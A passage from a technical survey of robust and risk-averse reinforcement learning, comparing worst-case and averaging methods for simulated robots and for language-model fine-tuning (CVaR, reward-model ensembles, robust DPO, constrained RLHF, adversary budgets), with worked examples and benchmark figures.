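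The method concentrates on harmful models but does not take the minimum over the set, so its score is not a lower bound for any particular model. If one setting in 1,000 makes the robot fall, about 90 percent of batches contain no such setting. A run can also land in the worst tenth through bad luck in an easy model. A successor, MRPO, optimizes the average and the worst case together. *User-Oriented Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it as the state of the art at the time.

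### An opponent that pushes the robot

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) made the adversary a second neural network. It applies forces to chosen points on the robot's body, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper, and a limit on the force replaces the uncertainty set.

1. Hold the adversary fixed and train the agent for a while on runs in which the adversary pushes it.
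2. Hold the agent fixed and train the adversary, whose reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed.
3. Keep alternating.

RARL keeps the maximum over policies and the minimum over disturbances, but it approximates the minimum with a learned adversary, which may not find the worst disturbance. The return against that adversary is therefore only an upper bound on the worst-case return, since a better adversary might lower it, whereas an exact robust planner's score is a lower bound on the return. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, add that gradient training can stop at policy and adversary networks that do not solve the robust problem.

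The forces also have to approximate the effects of the simulator's actual errors. A limited push at the foot can imitate some effects of a slippery floor, but it cannot reproduce everything that changes when the torso is three times as heavy.

### Several opponents at once

An agent trained against a single adversary can overfit to it. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary blows wind from the north or the south. If the adversary settles on north, the robot learns to lean north and may become unstable without the wind. An adversary that picks a new direction at every step doesn't help much, because the gusts cancel out. The robot needs to be prepared for a steady wind from either side, but a single adversary with an ordinary policy network cannot represent both possibilities.

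They tested the idea with an adversary that adds a signal to the agent's motor commands, up to a quarter of the agent's maximum. They trained several agents separately, each against its own adversary, and then swapped the adversaries. The agents had scored well against their own adversaries but did very badly against the others, although all the adversaries obeyed the same limit. Each agent had learned to exploit a weak point of its own adversary rather than learning a robust policy.

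Vinitsky and colleagues' remedy is to train several adversaries from different random starting weights and draw one for each run. Each adversary still minimizes the agent's return, but the agent maximizes its average return over the population, so the objective lies between the worst case and an average. The method offers no guarantee against an adversary outside the population, though agents trained against three adversaries still performed well when tested against different ones.

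They then ran the agents without any adversary on eight tasks that combined the highest and lowest friction values of a range on different parts of the body. The table gives the average return over these tasks and ten training runs. The last column is for agents trained on random masses and friction values from the same range.

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
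| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training against a population of adversaries worked better than training against a single one on the first two robots and made little difference on the third. Training on random settings worked best on two robots but failed on HalfCheetah, where the agents did well on slippery floors and poorly elsewhere.

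The failure of training on random settings is weak evidence against averaging as a goal. This training aims to maximize the average score across those settings, so if it had worked, its agents would have averaged at least as much as agents trained without any adversary. On a separate set of tasks covering the same masses and friction values as their training, they averaged 3,864, while the agents without an adversary averaged 5,659. When friction ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 instead of 0.1 to 0.9, the method worked and produced the most robust policy of all.

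### Worst-case targets for the value network

Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, stayed closest to the robust Bellman equation. Their method changes one step of an ordinary algorithm that trains a network to estimate values:

1. The agent acts in the nominal simulator, and the program stores each state, action and reward.
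2. For each stored step, the program repeats the action from the same state in three simulators with different settings, such as three pendulum lengths.
3. The value network scores the three resulting states, and the lowest score goes into the training target.

Because the physics is deterministic, the program needs only one next state from each simulator and doesn't have to estimate a worst-case mean from a single random transition. It must be able to set the simulators to any state. The minimum covers only three models, and the proof that errors shrink applies to exact values, not to a network's estimates. The set of models is also rectangular, so the adversary can change the pendulum's length between steps, although a real pendulum's length stays fixed.

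In nine simulated control tasks, with five training runs each, the robust agents beat the ordinary ones on settings that neither had trained on. On the two tasks where Mankowitz and colleagues checked, giving the ordinary agent three times as many episodes did not help, and the robust agent clearly beat an agent trained on a mixture of the three simulators. They present the second result as evidence that a worst-case objective generalizes better than an average one.

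The paper's own results make that explanation doubtful. A milder variant, whose target uses the average of the three scores instead of the lowest, also clearly beat the agent trained on the mixture. Something other than pessimism must explain at least part of the gap, perhaps how each method gathers and uses its data. The test settings probably favoured the pessimistic agent too. In the pendulum task, the training lengths were 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres and the test lengths were 1.5 to 1.7, which suits a method that concentrates on the longest training pendulum. The agent trained on the mixture relies on variety, and three settings provide very little.

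### Robust learning from recordings

Offline learning has no simulator in which to repeat an action, and each recorded transition shows a single next state. Panaganti and colleagues solved this problem for one kind of uncertainty set in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (2022). Their method, RFQI, lets the adversary move a share ρ of the probability. If the worst state is worth 0, the worst-case mean is

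the maximum over η of [ (1 − ρ) × η − the estimated mean of max(η − V, 0) ].

The earlier action has three possible next states, worth 10, 5 and 0 with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With ρ = 0.1, the best η is 10, and the formula gives 9 − (0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 10) = 7, the same value as the sorting method.

The best η depends on the state and action, so RFQI trains a second network to output it. This network takes the state and action as input but not the next state, so it can't adjust η to each sampled outcome. If it could, the worst-case mean would collapse into the ordinary mean. The rest of the formula is an average that can be estimated from single transitions.

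RFQI keeps the inner minimum in full. Its guarantee holds only if the recordings cover everything a good policy might run into and the networks can closely approximate the robust values. A designer with a fixed set of robot recordings cannot check either condition.

RAMBO, which Rigter and colleagues published in the same year, learns a model of the dynamics from the recordings. It then adjusts the model to lower the policy's value, but only as far as the model still fits the data. This adversarial adjustment can have very little influence in practice. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library that reimplements many of these algorithms, gave the adversarial term a weight of 0.0003 on five tasks and zero on Walker2d, where the method therefore trained without an adversary.

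### Domain randomization and the robots that transferred

Domain randomization has no adversary. It maximizes the average return over randomly sampled settings rather than the minimum return, so it does not guarantee a good return in any one model.

Domain randomization has the best-known successes on physical machines. Peng and colleagues (2018) trained a policy in simulation to push a puck to a target with a robot arm, varying the friction, masses, table height and controller gain. The policy then worked on the real arm. Vinitsky and colleagues also mention a quadcopter that learned to fly in simulation and a Baxter robot that learned to pivot an object in its grip.

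In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a neural network entirely in simulation to move the fingers of a real robot hand, while a conventional program worked out which faces to turn. The hand solved moderately scrambled cubes in 60 percent of attempts and the hardest scrambles in 20 percent.

OpenAI widened the ranges during training instead of fixing them in advance. Its program regularly set one parameter to the edge of its range, measured how well the network performed, and widened the range if the network did well. Training still maximized an average, but over conditions that kept getting harder. OpenAI did not train a worst-case policy for the same hand, so the result shows that averaging can work on a difficult physical task but not that it works better than the alternatives.

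### How memory changes the comparison

Peng et al. and OpenAI both used networks with memory. Memory matters because the settings stay the same for a whole run, so the agent can use the results of its first few actions to work out which system it faces.

Suppose a robot has to move the same crate 20 times without knowing whether it is light or heavy. A gentle push gives a reward of 10 if the crate is light and 0 if it is heavy. A hard push gives 10 if the crate is heavy, but if the crate is light, it breaks, the reward is 0 and the run ends. Using a trolley gives 6 either way, but the robot learns nothing about the weight.

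| Policy | Light crate | Heavy crate | Average, half heavy | Average, 98% heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the trolley | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Always push hard | 0 | 200 | 100 | 196 |
| Push gently once, then choose | 200 | 190 | 195 | 190.2 |

Among policies without memory, using the trolley has the best worst case, at 120. A policy with memory can try a gentle push first and switch to hard pushes if the crate doesn't move. Maximizing the average produces this policy when half the crates in the simulator are heavy, and its worst case is 190. The agent trained for the average therefore does better, even under the worst model, than the memoryless policy chosen for its worst case.

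The improvement comes from the memory, though. A worst-case method with memory would choose the same policy if the adversary had to pick one crate for the whole run. If the adversary could swap crates before every push, as a rectangular set allows, the trolley would be best again. RARL's opponent can also change its force at every step, so an agent trained against it gains less from learning to identify a constant condition.

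The last column shows where training for the best average result fails. If 98 percent of the simulated crates are heavy, the robot gets the best average by pushing hard immediately, which breaks every light crate. Memory doesn't help when the first mistake is irreversible and rare in training.

OpenAI found signs that its network identified the system. When the researchers erased the network's memory midway through a simulated run, the hand took longer over the next few moves and then sped up again. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that their agents had no memory, so the agents could not identify which adversary they faced.

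### Benchmarks with a common design

The most useful comparison of worst-case and average training comes from Zouitine and colleagues. They trained five methods on five simulated robots, with ten trainings per method and five million steps each. Three settings, such as the friction of the floor and the masses of body parts, varied for each robot. All the methods built on TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control. Two of them have not come up so far:

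- NR-MDP trains against an adversary that alters the agent's actions.
- M2TD3 gives the value network the simulator's settings as an extra input. Its adversary searches for the settings with the lowest predicted value, and the policy, which does not see the settings, trains against them.

After training, Zouitine and colleagues ran every policy on a grid of settings and recorded its lowest and average returns. In each column of the table, ordinary TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. The figures are averages over the five robots.

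| Method | Worst setting | Average setting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

M2TD3 and domain randomization, the two leading methods, each do best on the criterion they optimize. But scores vary so much between training runs that M2TD3's lead on the worst setting is clear only on Ant. On HalfCheetah, domain randomization did slightly better, and on the humanoid the scores varied by three to four units between runs. Domain randomization's lead on the average is clear on three robots.

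The ranges were also very wide. The mass of Ant's torso varied from less than a third of its normal value to nine times normal. RARL gave some protection against the worst settings but scored below ordinary TD3 on average. Zouitine and colleagues treat this as an example of robust training that produces policies of little practical use.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger benchmark, with more than sixty tasks and disturbances to observations, actions, rewards and dynamics. Its main experiments tested only one robust method, OMPO, under changes in a robot's physical dynamics. OMPO's return fell considerably when gravity and wind varied, or when the lengths of the robot's torso and foot did. The same test did not include domain randomization or RARL, so it does not show whether another approach would have lost less.

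The newest comparison, by Chen and colleagues, covers 20 algorithms and 220 altered conditions, with five training runs per algorithm. On a scale where two fixed reference returns mark 0 and 100, the robust methods as a group scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones under the mildest changes and 5.1 points higher under the strongest. But they count domain randomization, which averages over conditions, as a robust method, so this lead does not show that worst-case training beats averaging.

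Domain randomization ranked first among the individual methods when the dynamics changed, although its training varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by only 10 percent for the walking and hopping robots. But it ran on the algorithm SAC, while RARL ran on PPO and TRPO, and SAC-type methods generally scored higher on these robots whether or not they were robust. The main comparison does not test random settings and an adversary on the same underlying algorithm, so it is not a fair test between them. The training budgets also differed, from one million steps for the SAC methods to about five million for those with an adversary that alters observations.

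Comparing each method with its own underlying algorithm removes part of this problem. Online methods that trained in altered environments, including domain randomization and RARL, gained 6.6 points (95 percent interval 3.8 to 9.6). The offline methods gained less. Those that generate possible futures with a learned model gained 2.5 points, with an interval that includes zero. RFQI and RAMBO had no matching standard algorithm, so the benchmark gives no estimate of what their worst-case step contributed.

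Chen and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer. Plain domain randomization matched the best performance score, 99.6 percent, but never kept the joints within the permitted limit. SPiDR, which adds that limit to training along with a penalty for actions whose outcomes differ between simulators, got the same score and stayed within the limit in 84 percent of runs. Because plain domain randomization was trained without the limit, the result supports adding one but is only weak evidence against averaging over simulators.

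### Failure to scale or poor approximation

The evidence that worst-case training failed to scale comes mainly from robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) and related methods. When Vinitsky and colleagues altered mass and friction, training against a single adversary gave almost no improvement on any of the three robots. In a comparison by Zouitine and colleagues, RARL reduced average return and learned more slowly. The robots that transferred successfully from simulation to the laboratory had been trained to maximize average performance.

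Much of this evidence, though, comes from poor approximations of robust optimization. The tests with swapped adversaries show that the agents had not solved the robust problem they trained on, so their scores cannot show how well a solution would perform. NR-MDP agents trained against altered motor commands, but the benchmark tested them on changes in mass and friction. Many of the published scores are averages over test conditions, and no method can beat one that successfully maximizes that average. M2TD3 did better than domain randomization when its adversary searched the same settings as the test and the score was the worst case, but the margin is not clear on most robots.

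The second explanation fits the evidence better for small problems, where three settings vary and the designer knows which ones. It has not been properly tested on large problems. A proper test would compare both approaches using the same algorithm, memory and ranges, and would report the worst return as well as the average. None of these benchmarks does all of that, and all their scores come from simulation.

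A worst-case score also gets much harder to measure as the number of settings grows. With three settings and ten values for each, a grid has 1,000 models, and a program can try them all. With 20 settings, it has 10^20, which is too many to try. Random draws can estimate an average to the same precision in either case. The designer of a detailed simulator can therefore measure the average score that domain randomization is meant to improve, but can only search for the worst model and can't be sure of having found it.

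## Risk-averse and worst-case objectives in language model training

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In MDP terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added. The transition probabilities are therefore known exactly, so there is no need to guard against errors in them, as there would be for a robot dealing with unknown friction.

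In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model to maximize

mean reward − β × divergence from the original model,

where the second term is a Kullback-Leibler divergence that discourages large changes. The reward model's score is uncertain because it comes from a limited number of human judgements, and the mix of prompts and users can differ from the training data. The sampled answer is also random, because the language model draws each token from a probability distribution.

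Researchers have applied all the remedies to language model training in some form, using models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. These are research models, so the experiments do not show whether any developer trains a production model this way.

### Fine-tuning on the worst answers

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applies CVaR to RLHF. Its method, RA-RLHF, generates a batch of answers to different prompts, scores them and updates the model only on the worst ones. As in Greenberg and colleagues' method, alpha falls gradually to its target.

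In the tests, a model had to continue a film review positively or continue an online comment without toxicity. The table gives the average score on the hardest prompts, where higher is better.

| Model and task | RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, film reviews | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| GPT-2, Jigsaw comments | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| GPT-2, RealToxicityPrompts | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| GPT-J, film reviews | −1.51 | −1.11 |

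The GPT-2 figures are averages over three training runs. The toxicity results varied little between runs, but the film-review scores had standard deviations of about 0.4 and 0.5, so that gain is less certain. The GPT-J figures come from a single run.

RA-RLHF also scored higher than RLHF on average across all prompts, which is odd for a method that gives up some average reward to raise the lowest rewards. Either RLHF had not reached its optimum, or RA-RLHF moved further from the original model. RA-RLHF was slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive reviews, which is consistent with the second explanation.

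The tail in these experiments consists mostly of answers to hard prompts, rather than rare bad answers to ordinary prompts. Suppose half the prompts are hostile and their answers always score −2. The other half are friendly, and their answers score 3 nine times out of ten and −1 otherwise. At alpha = 0.1, the worst tenth of the batch contains only answers to hostile prompts, so the occasional bad answers to friendly prompts don't affect training.

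*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead computes CVaR separately for each prompt and averages the results. In the example, the friendly prompts then contribute −1 and the hostile ones −2. The method uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, with a small network that predicts the threshold for each prompt. It also gives the language model alpha as an input, so one model can serve users who want different amounts of caution.

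Their comparison includes RA-RLHF models trained at one alpha and scored at another, which shows the price of choosing the wrong level. These are the results for Pythia-70M, a very small language model:

| Alpha in training | Harmlessness, CVaR at 0.2 | Harmlessness, CVaR at 0.8 | Film reviews, CVaR at 0.2 | Film reviews, CVaR at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
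| 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Alpha given as an input | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

On the harmlessness task, training with too little caution lowered the tail score by about three points, while training with too much barely lowered the near-average score (alpha = 0.8). On film reviews, the most cautious training lowered the near-average score by about 0.1, though these scores varied by about 0.25 between runs. The harmlessness score does not measure whether an answer is useful, so a model that politely refused everything could do well on it. Too much caution may therefore harm a working assistant more than this score shows.

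### Taking the lowest of several reward scores

CVaR over sampled answers treats the reward model as correct. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) allows for errors in the reward model by training five of them on the same data with different random seeds. It compares three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

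Suppose the five models give answer X scores of 4, 4, 4, 4 and −2, and answer Y scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1. X has the higher mean, 2.8 to 1.8. Y has the higher minimum, 1 to −2, and also scores higher when half the variance is subtracted from the mean, 1.72 to −0.08.

Here the uncertainty set consists of the five reward models. Because the program takes the minimum separately for each answer, the adversary can use a different model each time, as with a rectangular set. If one model underrates short answers and another underrates long ones, the minimum is too low for both kinds, although no single model underrates both.

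Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true ones. The five small models, with 44 million parameters each, learned from its choices, and in some tests a quarter of these labels were wrong. One test used best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, for n up to 12,500. The ensembles improved the true score over a single small model by up to about 30 percent with correct labels and 75 percent with the wrong labels included. With the wrong labels included, the true score eventually fell as n grew when answers were selected by the mean of the five scores, but not when they were selected by the minimum or the variance penalty.

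When Coste and colleagues trained the language model itself, the two cautious rules needed the divergence penalty to stop the true score from falling late in training. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough with these rules, whereas a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

The minimum protects against overestimates as long as at least one of the five models does not overrate the answer. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that this condition often fails. They trained 25 reward models per task and size on human preference data, starting from five separately pretrained networks. Models that shared a pretrained network tended to share errors. In a test of best-of-n selection, a larger reward model judged the chosen summaries against those of the starting model. Summaries chosen with one reward model won 85.3 percent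 of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for an ensemble from one pretrained network and 90 percent for an ensemble from five.

Both ensemble figures use the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the minimum and found it "inferior to the alternatives" overall, although the differences were small and the cautious rules did slightly better with smaller reward models on summaries. All the rules failed when every model in the ensemble was wrong in the same way. For example, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in one dataset were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the model's answers were lists. Taking the minimum could not correct for this because the uncertainty set was too narrow.

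*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), by contrast, prefers the minimum reward score across the ensemble to both the mean and a lower confidence bound. Its reward models share one network and differ only in their last layer. This saves memory, but Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that such closely related models will share many errors.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are special cases or approximations of one formula:

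cautious reward = −β × log(the mean of exp(−reward/β)).

This formula is the exponential form of Howard and Matheson's certain equivalent, applied to uncertainty about the reward. It approaches the mean reward as β grows and the minimum as β nears zero. In between, it is roughly mean − variance/(2β), and exactly that if the possible rewards are normally distributed.

The approximation can be badly off when the ensemble is small and one model's score is far from the others. At β = 0.5, the formula gives answer X a score of −1.20, but the variance rule gives −2.96, which is lower than the score from any of the five models. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, so we can use the formula to see what each rule assumes, but not to tell which one trains better models.

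A developer can also make a system more risk-averse without retraining any model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from the reward during best-of-n selection. The penalty helps only if the estimate is large for unusual answers and small for typical ones.

### Preferences that shift after training

Even an accurate reward model describes only the people who supplied the data. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) therefore build an uncertainty set around the preference data. They start from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The loss for a pair is low if training has made the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The robust version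 is

minimize over language models [ the maximum, over data distributions in the set, of the mean loss ].

Suppose 90 percent of annotators prefer short answers to a certain kind of question, and the uncertainty set includes shares as low as 70 percent. Ordinary DPO fits the 90 percent share. The robust version fits 70 percent, the share in the set closest to an even split, so it learns a weaker preference for short answers.

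With a Kullback-Leibler set, each preference pair gets a weight proportional to exp(loss/τ), and a smaller τ means a stronger adversary. Like other Kullback-Leibler sets, this one leaves out anything missing from the data, which here means unrecorded preferences. In practice, the Wasserstein version adds a penalty when small changes to the examples would change the loss a lot.

In one test, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then evaluated it on preferences that shifted towards anger. Ordinary DPO deteriorated as the preferences shifted, while both robust versions stayed stable. They then trained Llama models and evaluated them on six standard tests. With the Kullback-Leibler set, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.72 on following instructions, against 0.62 for ordinary DPO, and 0.24 on mathematics, against 0.03. It did worse than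 ordinary DPO on multistep reasoning, scoring 0.34 against 0.44.

The GPT-2 test is better evidence than the six standard tests because it changes the preferences in a known direction, while the standard tests measure ability. The standard test results also omit the models' scores before tuning, so the robust version may have scored higher in mathematics because it preserved a skill that ordinary DPO damaged.

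The reported τ of 0.005 is also extreme. By the formula, a pair whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 500 million times its weight, so training concentrates on the few hardest pairs. A pair can be hard because it represents a minority or because an annotator mislabelled it by accident. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists limitations of robust DPO including systematically wrong labels, lower average usefulness, and distances that may not match what people consider similar.

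The proven guarantee for the robust versions is also weaker. The error bound for ordinary DPO shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, but the bound for the robust versions shrinks only with the fourth root. Halving the bound therefore takes 4 times as much data for ordinary DPO and 16 times as much for the robust versions. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could close this gap.

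*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) optimizes for the worst case both when fitting the reward model and when training the language model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) combines several DPO models by taking the minimum of the rewards they imply, which applies Coste and colleagues' rule to DPO. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by difficulty and optimizes for the worst-case group.

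### Limits on expected harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives harm its own measure so that training can limit it. Annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Their helpfulness judgements train a reward model, and their harmlessness judgements train a cost model. Lagrangian training then maximizes the language model's mean reward subject to a limit on its mean cost. Human evaluators found Alpaca-7B both more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of this training.

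*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) starts by requiring every possible answer to have a cost of at most zero. Because neural networks make that problem hard to solve, researchers replaced the requirement with a looser limit on the average cost.

That replacement is much weaker, because harmless answers have negative costs and can offset harmful ones. If nine in ten of a model's answers have a cost of −1 and the rest have a cost of 9, the mean cost is zero. Markov's inequality, which turned a limit on mean overloads into a limit on their probability, requires costs that are never negative. If costs range from −10 to 10, a mean of zero allows answers with a cost of 9 up to 53 percent of the time.

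HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), accounts for sampling error. It trains against a tightened cost limit, then tests the finished model's safety using an upper confidence bound on the average cost. Suppose 1,000 test answers have a mean cost of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 3. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound is then −0.04, so the model passes if the limit is zero. With only 400 answers and the same mean and standard deviation, the bound is +0.05 and the model fails. This test checks the average cost more reliably, but harmless answers can still offset harmful ones. If the costs come from a learned model, that model's errors also affect the test.

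A method called RAD addresses the offsetting more directly. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), it constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its mean. Other successors mainly simplify the computation. SafeDPO turns the constrained problem into supervised learning, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces Safe RLHF's continually adjusted multiplier with a fixed penalty.

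### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Training for mathematical reasoning is often risk-seeking instead. A program can check each final answer, so a wrong attempt does little harm if another attempt succeeds. The usual measure is Pass@k, which *SPS* (2026) defines as the expected maximum reward over k sampled answers. For right-or-wrong problems, this is the probability that at least one of the k answers is correct.

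Suppose one model solves 60 percent of problems every time and never solves the rest. A second model varies its methods and has a 50 percent chance on every problem. The first is better with a single attempt. With eight independent attempts, the first still solves 60 percent and the second solves 99.6 percent.

Maximizing Pass@k also directs training towards hard problems. If the chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 1 to 2 percent, Pass@8 rises from 7.7 to 14.9 percent. If the chance rises from 90 to 91 percent, Pass@8 barely changes, because it was already almost 100 percent. Both improvements raise the average single-attempt success rate by the same amount.

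According to *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025), risk-seeking helps because a pretrained model concentrates most of its probability on a few ways of solving a problem, and training for the average reward tends to reinforce them. Rewarding the best attempts gives rare successful methods more influence on training. With the paper's method, unlike with plain Pass@k training, the model keeps learning from problems it already solves most of the time.

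A model trained this way could become worse at single attempts, as the second model in the example was. But *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that Pass@k kept improving during training and single-attempt accuracy rose slightly, while ordinary training improved Pass@k only a little. The benefit of extra attempts still depends on a reliable way to pick out the correct one. If a user receives a single unchecked answer about a medicine, the chance that it is correct depends on the model's single-attempt accuracy, however high its Pass@k.

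## Setting the level of protection without excess caution

Every remedy so far has a setting that determines how much protection it gives: alpha for CVaR, the radius of an uncertainty set, or the limit on failures. A designer can measure whether a setting is too cautious by comparing two quantities:

price of protection = the best return under the nominal model − the protected policy's return under the nominal model

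benefit = the protected policy's return under the true model − the nominally best policy's return under the true model.

In the two-action example, B yields 75 − 58.4 = 16.6 less per run than A if the estimated failure rates are right. If both rates are at the top of their ranges, B yields 53.6 − 40 = 13.6 more. A designer who considers only these two cases and cares about the average should choose B only if the bad case has a probability above 55 percent, which is 16.6 / (16.6 + 13.6). A designer who uses the worst-case criterion would choose B however unlikely the bad case is.

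The designer can also check how wrong the estimates would have to be for B to be the better choice. If both true failure rates exceed their estimates by the same factor, B is better once that factor reaches 1.71. CVaR switches to B at the corresponding alpha of about 0.585 (1/1.71). If only A's estimate is wrong, B is better only if A's true failure rate exceeds about 0.083, rather than the estimated 0.05.

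Extra protection can raise the price and reduce the benefit at the same time. For the original cart, the figures relative to going fast on both legs are:

| Policy | Price at a breakdown rate of 0.1 | Benefit at 0.3 | Benefit at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, then fast | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Slow on both legs | 5.1 | 0.1 | 4.5 |

The second slow leg more than doubles the price, and it pays only if the breakdown rate exceeds 0.4.

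### A budget for the adversary

Rectangular sets let every state take its worst values at once. *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) addressed the same problem in single-stage optimization by limiting how many uncertain numbers can reach their worst values. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) applied this idea to MDPs by letting the adversary depart from the nominal model at most D times. With D = 0 the planner uses the nominal model, and with D equal to the number of steps it faces the usual worst case.

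If departures are independent, their probabilities determine a suitable D. Let m be the expected number of departures and L = ln(1/delta). With probability at least 1 − delta, the number of departures is at most

D = m + (L/3) × [1 + the square root of (1 + 18 × m/L)].

Suppose a delivery firm expects storms on 5 percent of the next 100 days. A van earns 10 on a clear day and loses 10 in a storm, while a truck earns 6 in any weather. The ordinary worst case has a storm every day, so the robust planner always sends the truck and earns 600. For 95 percent confidence, the formula gives 11.6, so the adversary is limited to 11 storms. (An exact calculation gives 9.) Sending the van every day earns at least 89 × 10 − 11 × 10 = 780 if there are no more than 11 storms, and 900 on average.

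Backward recursion finds the best policy if the state includes the number of departures the adversary has left:

1. For each action, compute the value if the adversary keeps to the nominal model and saves its budget.
2. Compute the value if it chooses the worst model in the set and has one departure fewer afterwards.
3. Score the action by the lower of the two values, and choose the action with the highest score.

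For the delivery firm, this means sending the van while the number of days left is more than five times the number of storms left in the budget. After 46 clear days, the adversary still has 11 storms for the remaining 54 days, so the planner switches to the truck, even though independent storms do not become more likely after a dry spell. Recalculating the budget for 54 days gives 7 storms, and the van is best again. The planner makes the opposite and more dangerous error after 11 storms have occurred, when it treats a twelfth as impossible.

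Mannor and colleagues tested the method on a simulated shop that orders stock for 100 days. About 10 customers arrive on a normal day and 20 on an occasional rush day. When D was close to the expected number of rushes, the shop earned about as much as it would have if the probability of a rush had been known. It did worse with D = 0 and with D = 100. The planner had an exact model of rush-day demand, so the test covered uncertainty about how often rushes happen but not about how large they are.

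The method also assumes that the planner can tell afterwards when a departure has occurred, which Grand-Clément calls a significant change from the usual robust MDP. A rush is easy to recognize, since only about 0.3 percent of ordinary days bring 20 or more customers. But it is hard to tell from a single breakdown whether the cart's breakdown rate was 0.1 or 0.3.

If the adversary must instead fix all its departures in advance, finding the best policy is NP-hard when transition probabilities are uncertain. Mannor and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for the case where only rewards are uncertain, but its policies may be randomized. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) shows that this case is NP-hard for deterministic policies, even with two stages and one reward that can change.

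The adversary in static CVaR also has a budget, as Chow and colleagues point out, but this budget limits the product of the changes in probability along a run rather than their number.

### Covering every estimate at once

Some excess caution comes from demanding that every interval be right at the same time. Take the earlier machine, which earns 1 per step until it fails and uses one of 50 parts at random in each step. Each part has an estimated failure rate of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.01. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, three ways of reaching 95 percent confidence give very different answers:

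| Uncertainty set | Highest average failure rate | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals that must all hold | 0.043 | 19.1 |
| One ellipsoid around all 50 estimates | 0.022 | 31.8 |
| An upper limit on the average rate alone | 0.012 | 45.0 |

The machine is worth 50.3 at the estimated rates. The ellipsoid limits the sum of the squared errors, so the 50 rates cannot all be far from their estimates. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) notes that with enough data such ellipsoids are the smallest possible confidence sets for the true model. But the ellipsoid guards against every pattern of errors, and this machine's value depends only on their average. The third set uses that fact, much as Petrik and Russell fitted their sets to the values of the next states.

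### Errors with a common cause

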